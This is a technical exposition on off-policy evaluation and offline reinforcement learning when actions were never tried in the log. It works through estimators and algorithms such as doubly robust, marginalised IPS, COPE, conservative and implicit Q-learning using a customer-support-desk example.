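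The doubly robust estimator starts from the same figure and uses the log to correct it. For each record, the analyst takes the gap between the actual and the predicted reward and multiplies it by the importance weight:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

Refunds to billing customers make up a quarter of the log and have a weight of 0.8, and their average reward is 0.1 higher than predicted. The correction is therefore $0.25 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, which raises the estimate to 0.60. The direct method would have given the same estimate if it had predicted the reward for refunds correctly.

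The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the predictor or the propensities are right. Dudík and colleagues show that its bias is the average over contexts of $\Delta\,(1 - p/\hat p)$, where $\Delta$ is the predictor's error on the target policy's action, $p$ is the true propensity of that action and $\hat p$ is the analyst's estimate of it. If both factors are 0.1, the bias is 0.01. In tests on nine public classification datasets, they revealed the outcome of one randomly chosen label per example and fitted a linear predictor. The predictor fitted badly, so the direct method had a large bias. IPS and the doubly robust estimator had almost no bias, and the doubly robust estimator varied less. However, every label had support in these tests.

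For a new action, $p$ is zero, so the second factor equals 1 whatever positive number the analyst uses for $\hat p$, and the predictor's whole error remains. London and Joachims, in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms* (2020), prove the corresponding result for exact propensities. When the logging policy supports all the old actions, the bias of the doubly robust estimator is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a \in \mathcal{U}(x)} \pi(a \mid x)\,\big(\hat q(x,a) - q(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

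The correction removes the predictor's error on old actions but not on new ones. (If the predictor always returns zero, the estimator becomes IPS and this formula gives the IPS bias.) If call-backs really solve 90% of billing problems, the desk's estimate of 0.60 is 0.18 too low, and if they solve 10%, it is 0.06 too high. In the second case, the uncorrected 0.58 is closer to the truth because the predictor's error on refunds happens to offset part of its error on call-backs.

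### What limits the predictor's error

London and Joachims also bound the predictor's average error under the target policy, which in turn limits the bias of both estimators. With rewards between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\big|\hat q(x,a)-q(x,a)\big|\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\hat q(x_i,a_i)-r_i\big| + \lambda + \mathrm{disc}(\pi_0,\pi) + 2R_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

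The first term on the right is the average error on the log. It compares predictions with individual rewards, so it includes noise that no predictor can remove. If refunds solve 80% of billing problems, a prediction of 0.8 still differs from the individual rewards, which are each 0 or 1, by 0.32 on average.

The term $\lambda$ is the smallest total error that any single predictor in the analyst's chosen class could achieve on the logging policy's actions and the target policy's actions together. It is zero if the class contains the true mean reward function. The analyst can't compute $\lambda$ from the log because it depends on the true rewards of new actions.

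The discrepancy, $\mathrm{disc}(\pi_0,\pi)$, is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in the class, between a pair's average disagreement under one policy and its average disagreement under the other. It is large when two predictors can agree on one policy's actions but disagree widely on the other's. An analyst can estimate it from contexts and actions, without rewards.

The last two terms shrink as the log grows. $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can fit pure noise, and it falls with more data for most commonly used classes. The final term is needed for the bound to hold with high probability. With five thousand records and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 0.017.

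At the desk, the choice of features moves error from one term to another. A class that allows a separate number for every pair of query type and action contains the true reward function, so $\lambda = 0$. But two functions in that class can agree on the whole log and differ by 1 on call-backs, and the discrepancy is 0.55. The two-feature class forces call-backs and troubleshooting to have the same prediction, which lowers the discrepancy to 0.30. If call-backs actually solve 90% of billing problems, no function in this class fits both actions, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.15. The bound is also very loose here. For the first class, the noise and the discrepancy alone add up to 0.92, while no error can exceed 1, so the bound is more useful for explaining where errors come from than for estimating their size.

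### Training for a policy that doesn't exist yet

Dudík and colleagues had already warned that analysts fit the predictor without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate for actions that policy rarely takes and inaccurate for those it takes often. London and Joachims propose reweighting the training records. The analyst looks for the policy over the old actions with the smallest discrepancy from the target policy, then trains the predictor as if that policy had produced the log.

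With the desk's two features, a policy that troubleshoots all technical queries and 60% of billing queries, and refunds the other billing customers, has zero discrepancy from the manager's proposal. This is because no predictor in the class can distinguish the two policies. But if call-backs solve 90% of billing problems, $\lambda$ is now 0.18, the same as the error in the doubly robust estimate. The error remains because reweighting only emphasises old actions with features similar to the new one's, and the data still contain no record of the new action.

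The procedure also requires a known target policy. An analyst who wants to find the best policy usually trains the predictor first and then derives a policy from it, for instance by choosing the action with the highest predicted reward. The best predictor therefore depends on a policy that is itself derived from the predictor, which London and Joachims call a "chicken-and-egg" problem. They suggest training for a stand-in policy, which could choose uniformly among all actions, old and new, if the analyst has no better guess. The analyst would then keep the final policy close to the stand-in. This limits the discrepancy between the training data and the final policy, which can't exceed the discrepancy between the training data and the stand-in plus the discrepancy between the stand-in and the final policy. They leave developing this idea to future work. A final policy that stays close to uniform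 is also likely to choose poor actions often.

### Actions with the same description

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, use features without fitting a reward predictor. An action embedding is a list of numbers or categories that describes an action, such as a film's genre and director. Their estimator, marginalised IPS, compares how often the two policies produce each description $e$, instead of how often they take each action:

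$$\hat V_{\text{MIPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(e_i \mid x_i, \pi)}{p(e_i \mid x_i, \pi_0)}\,r_i.$$

At the desk, the logging policy gave half of billing customers a conversation but no money, and the manager's proposal would do so for 60% of them. Each record of such a conversation therefore gets a weight of 1.2, and each refund a weight of 0.8. The estimate for the proposal is 0.60, because a new action gets the average reward of the logged actions that share its description.

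The estimator is unbiased under two conditions. The first, common embedding support, requires that in each context the logging policy had some chance of producing every description the target policy might produce. This can hold even if the logging policy never took some actions. The second, no direct effect, requires the action to affect the reward only through its description, so that once we know the context and the description, knowing the action adds no information about the reward.

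The desk satisfies the first condition, but the second probably fails. The person who calls back is a specialist, who may be able to fix billing errors that the ordinary staff can't. If so, call-backs solve more problems than troubleshooting despite having the same description, and the estimate is too low. Adding a third feature, whether the customer talks to a specialist, would make the second condition more plausible but violate the first, since no logged action involved a specialist. In general, a more detailed description makes it safer to treat matching actions as equivalent, but makes it harder to find logged actions that match a new one.

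Saito and Joachims tested the estimator on simulated data with 1,000 actions, removing support from up to 900 of them. As they removed support, the error hardly changed with exact weights but grew when they estimated the weights from the log. The simulated rewards depended only on the context and the description, so the actions had no direct effect. In another test, they withheld some of the 20 features that determined the rewards. Accuracy was best with four features missing, or eight if the weights were exact, because the coarser descriptions reduced the variance by more than they added in bias. Dropping features can therefore help when there are many actions and few records of each. But if the dropped feature is the one that sets a new action apart, the estimate assumes that the feature doesn't matter.

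When no good description of the actions exists, analysts can learn one from the log. In *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) train a reward predictor and use its internal representation of each action as the embedding in marginalised IPS. They show that this is close to a direct method that predicts an action's reward as a weighted average of all the logged rewards, giving more weight to actions with nearby embeddings. A predictor can learn which actions are alike even if it predicts rewards poorly. In a simulation with 1,000 actions and 1,000 records, the mean squared error was 62.3 for the direct method with a linear predictor, 0.70 for IPS and 0.55 for the learned embeddings.

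But it learns this from each action's own records, and a new action has none. One version takes only the action's identity as input, so it has no basis for placing a new action near any other. Versions that also use supplied features could place it, but they would again depend on those features. The tests on real data don't show how well this would work, because both papers use logs from an online fashion shop that chose among 240 items uniformly at random, so every item had support.

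### Adding up the effects of features

Marginalised IPS needs a logged action with the same full description as the new action. An analyst who assumes that each feature contributes separately to the reward doesn't need such a match. Suppose a streaming service has tried three thumbnails for a film: a plain one, one with a large title and one with a face.

| Mean score | Small title | Large title |
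|---|---|---|
| No face | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Face | 0.5 | never shown |

The large title adds 0.1 and the face adds 0.3. If the effects add up, a thumbnail with both will score $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6$, the best of the four. But perhaps the large title covers the face, an interaction of −0.4 that brings the true score down to 0.2. In that case, a service that relied on the additive model would replace a thumbnail that scores 0.5 with one that scores 0.2. The service couldn't detect the interaction from the log, because the three logged averages exactly determine the model's three quantities, and the model therefore fits the log perfectly whether or not the interaction exists.

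The method for adding up such effects comes from *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016), which considers a search engine that fills several slots on a page and records only one reward for the whole page. With five slots and ten different candidates for each, there are 100,000 possible pages, and IPS would need records of the pages that the target policy would show. The researchers assume instead that a page's mean reward is the sum of a contribution from each slot, which leaves only 50 numbers to find. Their pseudoinverse estimator recovers these contributions by linear regression, separately in each context. Under the additive assumption, the amount of data it needs typically grows with the number of slots times the number of candidates, instead of exponentially with the number of slots. The proof that the estimator is unbiased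 doesn't cover new pages, because it still requires that the logging policy could have shown every page that the target policy might show.

Kishimoto and colleagues apply the estimator to new actions by treating each feature of an action as a slot. They replace full support with independent support, which requires the logging policy to have had some chance of producing every value of every feature in every context, though not every combination. They also adopt the additive assumption, which they call linearity:

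$$q(x,a) = \sum_{l=1}^{d} q_l\big(x, f_l(a)\big),$$

where $f_l(a)$ is the value of the action's $l$-th feature. The three-thumbnail log satisfies independent support, because it contains both title sizes and thumbnails with and without a face.

They state that these two conditions make the estimator unbiased, but the conditions aren't always enough. Suppose effects do add up, and the service had shown only the plain thumbnail, scoring 0.2, and the one with both features, scoring 0.6. Every feature value has support, but we can tell from the log only that the large title and the face together add 0.4, not how much each adds alone. The pseudoinverse divides that 0.4 equally between them, so it predicts 0.4 for a large title without a face, when the true figure is 0.3. The proof assumes that the logged actions determine the feature effects as fully as all the permitted combinations would, which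 is false here. The estimator needs a log whose actions can be added and subtracted to build the new one. The three-thumbnail log meets this requirement because the large title plus the face minus the plain thumbnail gives the new combination, with a predicted score of $0.3 + 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.6$.

Kishimoto and colleagues allow for interactions by weakening linearity to local linearity. Features within a chosen group may interact in any way, while the rest must still contribute separately. The logging policy must then have supported every combination of values within the group. With five features of three values each, a group of two requires 9 combinations, and a group of all five requires all 243, which is full support again.

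Suppose all the thumbnails so far had their title at the top, and the service has now also shown the one with a large title and a face, which scored 0.2. A plain thumbnail with its title at the bottom scored 0.25, which is 0.05 more than the plain one with its title at the top. If title size and face form the group, the model predicts $0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25$ for a thumbnail with a face and a large title at the bottom. But if the large title at the top did badly because it covered the face, moving it to the bottom might raise the score to 0.65. The model can represent the observed interaction between title size and face, but it treats that interaction as the same wherever the title is.

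### Choosing among new thumbnails and videos

Kishimoto and colleagues want to find good policies, so they estimate the direction in which to adjust a policy's parameters to increase its value. One estimate comes from their local version of the pseudoinverse, which covers new actions but relies on local linearity. Another comes from doubly robust estimation, which makes no assumption about how the features of old actions combine but doesn't lead the policy to choose new actions. Their final method, PONA, takes a weighted average of the two estimates. A weight of 1 uses only the pseudoinverse estimate, and a weight of 0 uses only the doubly robust one.

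To set the mixing weight, they propose trying several values and keeping the one whose policy does best on held-out data, as estimated by IPS or the doubly robust estimator. But held-out records from the same log contain no new actions either, so IPS will count every new action as zero, and the doubly robust estimator will depend on its predictor. An operator can instead set a minimum share of new actions. In the experiments, raising this minimum produced policies that chose more new actions but had somewhat lower overall value.

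The researchers first tested the method on simulated data with the 243 actions described above, averaging over 200 runs. PONA matched the doubly robust method in overall value while also choosing new actions, which the doubly robust method never did. With 2,000 or more records, the local pseudoinverse alone picked particularly well among new actions, but its overall value was lower. Plain regression on the features picked among new actions about as well as PONA did. When they added an interaction among all five features, which violates local linearity, the local pseudoinverse got steadily worse. PONA declined less because the tuning step moved weight to the doubly robust part.

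The second test used KuaiRec, a dataset from a video app that records how long 1,411 users watched nearly every one of 3,327 videos. The researchers therefore knew the outcome of almost any recommendation, including ones they left out of the simulated log. They described videos by a tag and three levels of category, which gave 117 actions, and used the share of the video that a user watched as the reward. Plain feature regression and the original pseudoinverse both chose among new actions no better than chance, while PONA did much better. The researchers attribute the failures to the larger number of values per feature, which makes it harder to learn rewards for new combinations.

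This result suggests that features alone may not solve the problem, even though the same kind of regression had worked well in simulation. PONA's success may not carry over to a real catalogue, because the researchers chose the old videos so that the log met the support condition as far as possible. They also measured the average reward of the new actions that each policy chose, relative to choosing at random. A method can do well on this measure by ranking new actions correctly, even if it misjudges all of their rewards by the same amount. It could then still be wrong about whether a new action is better than an old one, which is what the support desk manager wants to know.

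### Borrowing records from elsewhere

If another branch of the company has already offered call-backs, its records contain the evidence that the desk lacks. Natsubori and colleagues use "target domain" for the place where the new policy will run and "source domains" for the other places. An action that is new in the target domain can already have been tried in a source domain. If we count the domain as part of the context, that action is unsupported in only some contexts of the pooled data.

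Pooling the records would ignore differences between domains, so Natsubori and colleagues group similar domains into clusters and treat the reward as the sum of a part shared by the cluster and a part specific to each domain. Their estimator, COPE, is a version of the doubly robust estimator. It reweights records from the whole cluster to estimate the shared part and uses a reward predictor to adjust for the rest. Its support condition is that for each action the target policy might take in a context, at least one domain in the cluster had some chance of taking that action in that context. When this condition holds, COPE is unbiased if the predictor correctly estimates the difference in reward between each source domain and the target domain for every action, even if its predictions are otherwise too high or too low.

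Suppose call-backs solve 70% of billing problems at the other branch, and refunds solve 90% there but 80% at the first desk. If the predictor subtracts 0.1 from every success rate at the other branch to estimate the rate at the first desk, its estimate for call-backs is 0.6. The proposal is then worth 0.69, less than the refund policy's 0.75. But perhaps the first desk has better specialists, and call-backs there would solve 85% of billing problems. The proposal would then be worth 0.765, more than the refund policy. An evaluator can use the first desk's log to test the assumed 0.1 difference for refunds and troubleshooting, but not for call-backs.

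Natsubori and colleagues tested COPE on 30 videos from KuaiRec, with ten simulated domains of 100 records each. As they raised the share of new actions in the target domain to 80%, COPE remained the most accurate method and its bias stayed small. IPS and the doubly robust estimator, using only the target domain's log, became more biased. Their total error didn't rise quickly because fewer supported actions meant lower variance.

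The domains in this test differed in their mix of users and in their logging policies, but a given user had the same expected response to a given video in every domain. The experiment shows that COPE can use another domain's records well when the same users would respond the same way in both. It doesn't test what happens when an action works better for the same user in one domain than in another.

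## Why value estimates fail on untried actions in offline reinforcement learning

At the support desk, every query has so far involved a single choice, with no effect on later queries. Many decisions instead come in sequences. A doctor who changes a dose sees the patient again a week later, in a condition that depends partly on that dose. Reinforcement learning deals with such sequences, and offline reinforcement learning does so using only a fixed log. Researchers call the context at each step the state, written $s$. The decision-maker takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define a policy's value as its expected total reward, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

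$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big].$$

IPS works poorly on long sequences because it multiplies the weights of all the steps in a run. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always takes the same one. Only about one logged run in a million matches the target policy at every step, and IPS gives all the others a weight of zero. But if all 20 choices arise in the same state, a modest log is enough to estimate the average reward of each action there. Most offline methods therefore estimate a value for each state-action pair instead of reweighting whole runs.

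### How one bad guess spreads

The Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. If the decision-maker acts as well as possible afterwards, the function is written $Q^*$, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Q-learning turns this equation into a training procedure that starts with a rough estimate $\hat Q$. For each logged step, it computes the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$ and moves $\hat Q(s,a)$ towards it. This update is called a Bellman backup, and training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. The log supplies the state, action, reward and next state, but the maximum covers every possible next action, including those that nobody took.

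Suppose the support desk gets a second chance at some billing queries. An immediate refund closes the case and solves 80% of problems, as before. Troubleshooting solves 30%, and the other 70% become open complaints. The log shows that a refund solves 50% of open complaints and a written explanation solves 20%. The desk has never called back a customer with an open complaint. A call-back would solve 30% of them, but suppose a neural network fitted to the log predicts 95%. Each query takes at most two steps, so we can set $\gamma = 1$.

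| First action | True value with the best follow-up | Q-learning's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Troubleshooting | $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ | $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.95 = 0.965$ |

Q-learning therefore recommends troubleshooting followed by a call-back, which actually solves $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 51\%$ of problems. A wrong guess about an action the desk never took has reversed the ranking of two actions it took thousands of times. The training error does not reveal this mistake, because 0.965 is exactly the target the backup computed. More records of troubleshooting would only bring the estimate closer to 0.965.

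If the network had instead predicted 5% for call-backs, the maximum would have selected the refund, and the estimate for troubleshooting would have been right. The maximum passes overestimates of untried actions back to earlier states and discards most underestimates.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) named this problem bootstrapping error. The paper shows that the error in a state-action pair's estimate is at most the new error from fitting the target plus $\gamma$ times the largest expected error among the next actions. If each round of fitting can add $\delta$, the total error can reach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

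A learner that could act would soon find the mistake. It would offer some call-backs, see that they solve only 30% of complaints and lower its estimate. As Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out, an offline learner has no such opportunity. (They add that training never asks about unseen states, since every next state comes from the log.)

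### The best-looking of many actions

Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes an overestimate like the network's 95% likely. Suppose several actions are equally good, and each estimate is right on average but has an independent, normally distributed error. The action with the highest estimate is then the one with the largest positive error. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it also contributes to the over-optimisation of reward models. The entry *Optimizer's curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes a calculation by Smith and Winkler for three actions, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an approximate figure for 30. The same calculation works for any number of actions.

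| Equally good actions | Average overestimate of the apparent best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The effect is smaller if some actions are clearly better than others, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) confirms with simulations. It is also smaller if the errors tend to go in the same direction, as a neural network's errors on similar actions often do.

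Overestimation is worst for untried actions because their estimates have larger errors. Suppose ten logged actions have estimates with a standard deviation of 0.02, ten untried ones have estimates with a standard deviation of 0.3, and all twenty have the same true value. An untried action will have the highest estimate more than 99% of the time, and that estimate will be about 0.46 too high on average. A log four times as long would halve the errors for the logged actions but leave those for the untried actions unchanged, so an untried action would be even more likely to have the highest estimate.

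### Expert data and negative returns

In 2019 Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the failure on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running forwards. They trained a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, on a log of an expert policy's behaviour without letting it collect new data. Soft actor-critic trains a second network to find actions with high Q-values, because the possible combinations of motor forces can't all be listed.

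The resulting policies had a total reward below zero, but their estimated Q-values were so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. Larger logs didn't fix the problem, although it looked like overfitting, which more data normally reduces. The researchers concluded that the backups were using values for actions far from anything in the log. Others had already noticed that unseen actions made training unstable, but this paper made the diagnosis of bootstrapping error that later work builds on.

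A comparison with random data supports the diagnosis. The same kind of algorithm often did well on logs from a policy that acted at random, even though random behaviour earns little reward. A random policy gives every action some chance, so there are fewer untried actions whose values the backup can overestimate. An expert's log contains almost no mistakes, so it provides almost no evidence that mistakes reduce reward. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of untried actions, because random and expert policies also visit different states.

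Q-learning can also fail because of the class of functions used to fit Q-values. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 proof that repeated backups can diverge with unlimited data, even if that class contains the correct Q-function. Each backup produces a new target, and if the class can't represent it, the fitting error may grow from one round to the next. Huge Q-values alone therefore don't prove that untried actions caused the problem.

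### Covering one policy or all of them

To say how much data is enough, theorists compare how often the target policy and the log visit each pair of state and action. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of the target policy's steps spent on a pair, with later steps discounted, and $d^D(s,a)$ the pair's share of the log. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

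If a state-action pair makes up 30% of the target policy's steps but 1% of the log, the coefficient is at least 30. If the target policy ever takes an action in a state where the log has no record of it, the coefficient is infinite. In the 20-step coin-tossing example, where every choice is made in the same state, the coefficient is only 2.

Jiang and Xie prove that, with $n$ logged steps, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most a constant times

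$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate Q-functions, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. A policy whose coefficient is 100 times as large needs 100 times as much data for the same guarantee. The theorem also assumes that backing up any candidate function gives another candidate function, which rules out the kind of divergence proved in 1996.

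Evaluation can still be possible when the coefficient is infinite. If every candidate is a weighted sum of known features, the log only has to cover the combinations of features that the target policy uses. Three logged thumbnails could then determine the value of a fourth, provided the effects of their features are additive.

Finding a good policy is harder than evaluating a given one. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value may pick any policy it overrates. A guarantee for such a learner therefore requires good coverage of every policy under consideration, known as all-policy coverage. This condition can be impossible to satisfy. If two actions at each step lead to different states and paths never rejoin, there are about a million paths after 20 steps, and at least one must account for less than a millionth of the data logged at the final step.

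Single-policy coverage requires the log to cover only one good policy, which is much more realistic. If a hospital's doctors mostly treat patients well, its log covers good treatment, even if it contains few examples of the many ways to treat patients badly.

### Choosing by the lowest plausible value

With pessimistic value estimates, it is enough for the data to cover a single policy. For one decision at the support desk, the log this time contains 1,250 refunds and four call-backs, and all four call-backs solved the problem.

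| Action | Average reward in the log | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Call-back | 1.00 | 0.40 to 1.00 |

A learner that trusts the averages chooses the call-back. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the intervals and chooses the refund.

To see what this guarantees, write $L(a)$ for the lower end of an action's interval, $\hat a$ for the action with the highest lower end, and $a^*$ for any action we want to compare it with. If the true rewards lie within their intervals, then $q(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a)$. Since the learner chose $\hat a$ for its lower end, $L(\hat a) \ge L(a^*)$. Together these give

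$$q(a^*) - q(\hat a) \;\le\; q(a^*) - L(a^*).$$

The learner's loss relative to $a^*$ is therefore at most the amount by which it underestimates $a^*$. Uncertainty about the other actions doesn't affect this bound, because the lower end of an action's range can't exceed its true reward. In the example, the loss relative to a refund is at most 0.04, however little data the log has on call-backs. The loss relative to a call-back could be as large as $1.00 - 0.78 = 0.22$.

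For sequences, Jiang and Xie describe a learner that keeps every candidate Q-function that is consistent with the log. It scores each policy by the lowest value any of these functions gives it, then picks the policy with the highest score. At the desk, the log is consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for calling back an open complaint, so troubleshooting followed by a call-back scores only 0.3. Troubleshooting followed by a refund scores 0.65 and an immediate refund scores 0.8, so the learner picks the immediate refund.

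The resulting guarantee resembles the earlier bound but depends only on the coefficient of the comparison policy. Even if the log doesn't cover the optimal policy, the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the log covers well.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, extend this kind of guarantee to logs that record only one overall score per run. With $H$ steps per run and $n$ runs, their pessimistic algorithm falls short of the best policy by at most about $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the best policy's coefficient. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the $H^2/\sqrt{n}$ part in general, even when $C$ is at most 2. If a run counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any algorithm may need on the order of $2^H$ runs, even when the data cover a good policy well.

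A pessimistic learner passes over good actions that nobody has tried, the same drawback that Higbee pointed out in worst-case rules. The mistake also persists, because a desk that follows the pessimistic policy produces another log without call-backs.

### Three ways to restrain the backup

The pessimistic learner with these guarantees is hard to build with neural networks because it must search every Q-function that fits the log. A simpler alternative subtracts an uncertainty margin from each estimate, but reliable margins are hard to get for nonlinear models. Practical algorithms therefore use rougher methods.

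**Support constraints** remove untried actions from the maximum. Kumar and colleagues allow a policy to take an action only if its logging probability exceeds a threshold. For an open complaint, only refunds and explanations remain, so the backup uses 0.5 and gives troubleshooting its correct value of 0.65.

The constraint limits which actions the policy can choose, but lets it choose them more or less often than the logging policy did. An earlier method, batch-constrained Q-learning, kept the whole distribution of actions close to the log's. If the log comes from random behaviour, that makes the new policy almost random too, even when the data show which actions are good. Lowering the threshold in the 2019 method allows more potentially good actions, but also more actions with unreliable value estimates.

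The researchers' algorithm, BEAR, applies the constraint approximately by comparing actions sampled from the policy with actions sampled from the log. They tested it on simulated robots with logs from random, partly trained and near-optimal policies. It was the only algorithm in their comparison that learned well from both random and near-optimal logs. Ordinary Q-learning methods failed on the near-optimal logs, and batch-constrained Q-learning failed on the random ones. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined during long training runs.

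**Conservative Q-learning** leaves every action available but lowers the values of actions that the policy takes more often than the logging policy did. In the 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training error:

$$\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The first term pushes down the values of the policy's actions, and the second pushes up the values of the logged actions. If the learner can set each value separately, the learned value of a logged action is its usual target minus $\alpha\,(\pi/\pi_0 - 1)$.

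Suppose the desk logged refunds and explanations equally often for open complaints, and the new policy gives refunds 90% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty lowers the estimated value of a refund from 0.5 to 0.42 and raises that of an explanation from 0.2 to 0.28. The policy's estimated value is then about 0.41, below its true value of 0.47. The penalty therefore makes the estimate too low for the policy as a whole, even though it makes the estimate for explanations too high.

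The researchers prove that a large enough $\alpha$ makes the estimate a lower bound on the policy's value. But the proof assumes that every action has positive probability in the log. For an untried action, $\pi/\pi_0$ is infinite. If the learner could set that action's value separately, the penalty would lower it without limit, because no record would raise it again. In a neural network, the values of similar logged actions limit this fall, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises. In the researchers' experiments, the method's policies nevertheless often earned two to five times the return of earlier methods.

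Learning only from logged actions avoids using value estimates for untried actions during training. *ISEP* (Chen, Zhu and Ji, 2026) describes the best-known version, implicit Q-learning. Implicit Q-learning replaces the maximum over actions with an expectile, a kind of average that gives extra weight to high values, with the amount set by a parameter $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the expectile is the ordinary mean, and as $\tau$ nears 1 it approaches the value of the best logged action. The final policy imitates logged actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values.

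When refunds and explanations are equally common and $\tau = 0.9$, the estimated value of an open complaint is 0.47, close to the best available value of 0.5. If refunds make up only 10% of the records, the estimate drops to 0.35. The method can therefore undervalue a good action just because the logging policy rarely took it. Setting $\tau$ closer to 1 would help, but then very few records would determine the estimate. Chen and colleagues say that values of 0.7 to 0.9 are usual in practice.

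### Extrapolating a short distance

These methods, if applied strictly, treat a dose of 15 milligrams as untried even if the log contains many doses of 14 and 16. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, argue that such caution makes Q-functions needlessly inaccurate. They consider extrapolation safe within the log's convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of logged state-action pairs, and in a limited zone around it. If all patients were alike and the logged doses ran from 10 to 20 milligrams, the hull would contain 15 and the surrounding zone might contain 21.

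They show that within this region, the network's values for an untried pair and the nearest logged pair can differ by only a limited amount, which depends on the distance between the pairs. The proof simplifies the problem by assuming a very wide network, which behaves much like a linear model. The result rules out wildly high estimates, but it doesn't limit how far the network's predictions can be from the true values. To show that the estimates are accurate, the researchers also assume that true values change smoothly and that each untried action is close enough to a logged one.

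That assumption can fail in the middle of the hull. Chen and colleagues give the example of passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Both actions are good, but their average hits the obstacle. If the log contains only successful passes on both sides, the average lies inside the hull, and nothing in the data shows that it is bad.

SQOG, an algorithm by Yao and colleagues, adds small random changes to logged actions and trains the network to give the altered actions values similar to the originals'. The team checked its estimates on a simulated double pendulum with a one-dimensional action, where they could compute the true values. In the two states that occurred most often in the log, the best action lay in a gap between logged actions or just outside their range. SQOG's estimates were accurate for most actions, while a method that keeps the policy close to the log misjudged the values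 of actions in the gaps. Although the check covers only two states, it compares estimates directly with true values, unlike benchmark scores.

Chen and colleagues extrapolate differently. Their method, ISEP, estimates a state's value as a weighted average of implicit Q-learning's expectile, with weight $1-p$, and the estimated value of actions that the current policy proposes, with weight $p$. The proposed actions may be untried. They prove that a small enough $p$ keeps the estimate from exceeding the best achievable value. They assume that the logged actions are worse than the best ones, so that underestimation from the log offsets overestimation of the proposed actions.

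The bound on $p$ is restrictive. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem allows estimates for proposed actions to be as high as 200. If the best achievable value is 80 and the logged part of the estimate falls 10 short of it, $p$ can be at most $10/(120+10) \approx 0.08$. In the experiments, values of 0.3 and 0.5 worked best, so the theorem probably doesn't explain the method's success. Training diverged when $p$ was 0.9 or higher.

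In one toy problem, the log contained 10,000 actions spread evenly over a square. The best action was at one corner, and a region of very low reward lay some distance beyond it. With $p$ at 0.3 or 0.5, the policy settled near the best action, and with $p = 1$ it went into the bad region. But the log contained no sign of that region, so a moderate $p$ might have led there too if the region had begun just outside the corner.

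Both papers report results on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The table gives averages for simulated walking, running and hopping.

| Method | Yao and colleagues, 12 datasets | Chen and colleagues, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the log | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 61.8 | 74.6 |
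| Implicit Q-learning | 59.9 | 77.0 |
| SQOG | 70.7 | not tested |
| ISEP, simple policy | not tested | 84.0 |
| ISEP, flow-based policy | not tested | 91.5 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because Yao and colleagues include three datasets from random policies, on which every method scores low. Without those datasets, SQOG averages 87.7. The flow-based version of ISEP also uses a more flexible policy, which can represent several distinct good actions at once. The gain from 77.0 to 84.0 is a fairer measure of what extrapolation adds, since ISEP with $p = 0$ amounts to implicit Q-learning.

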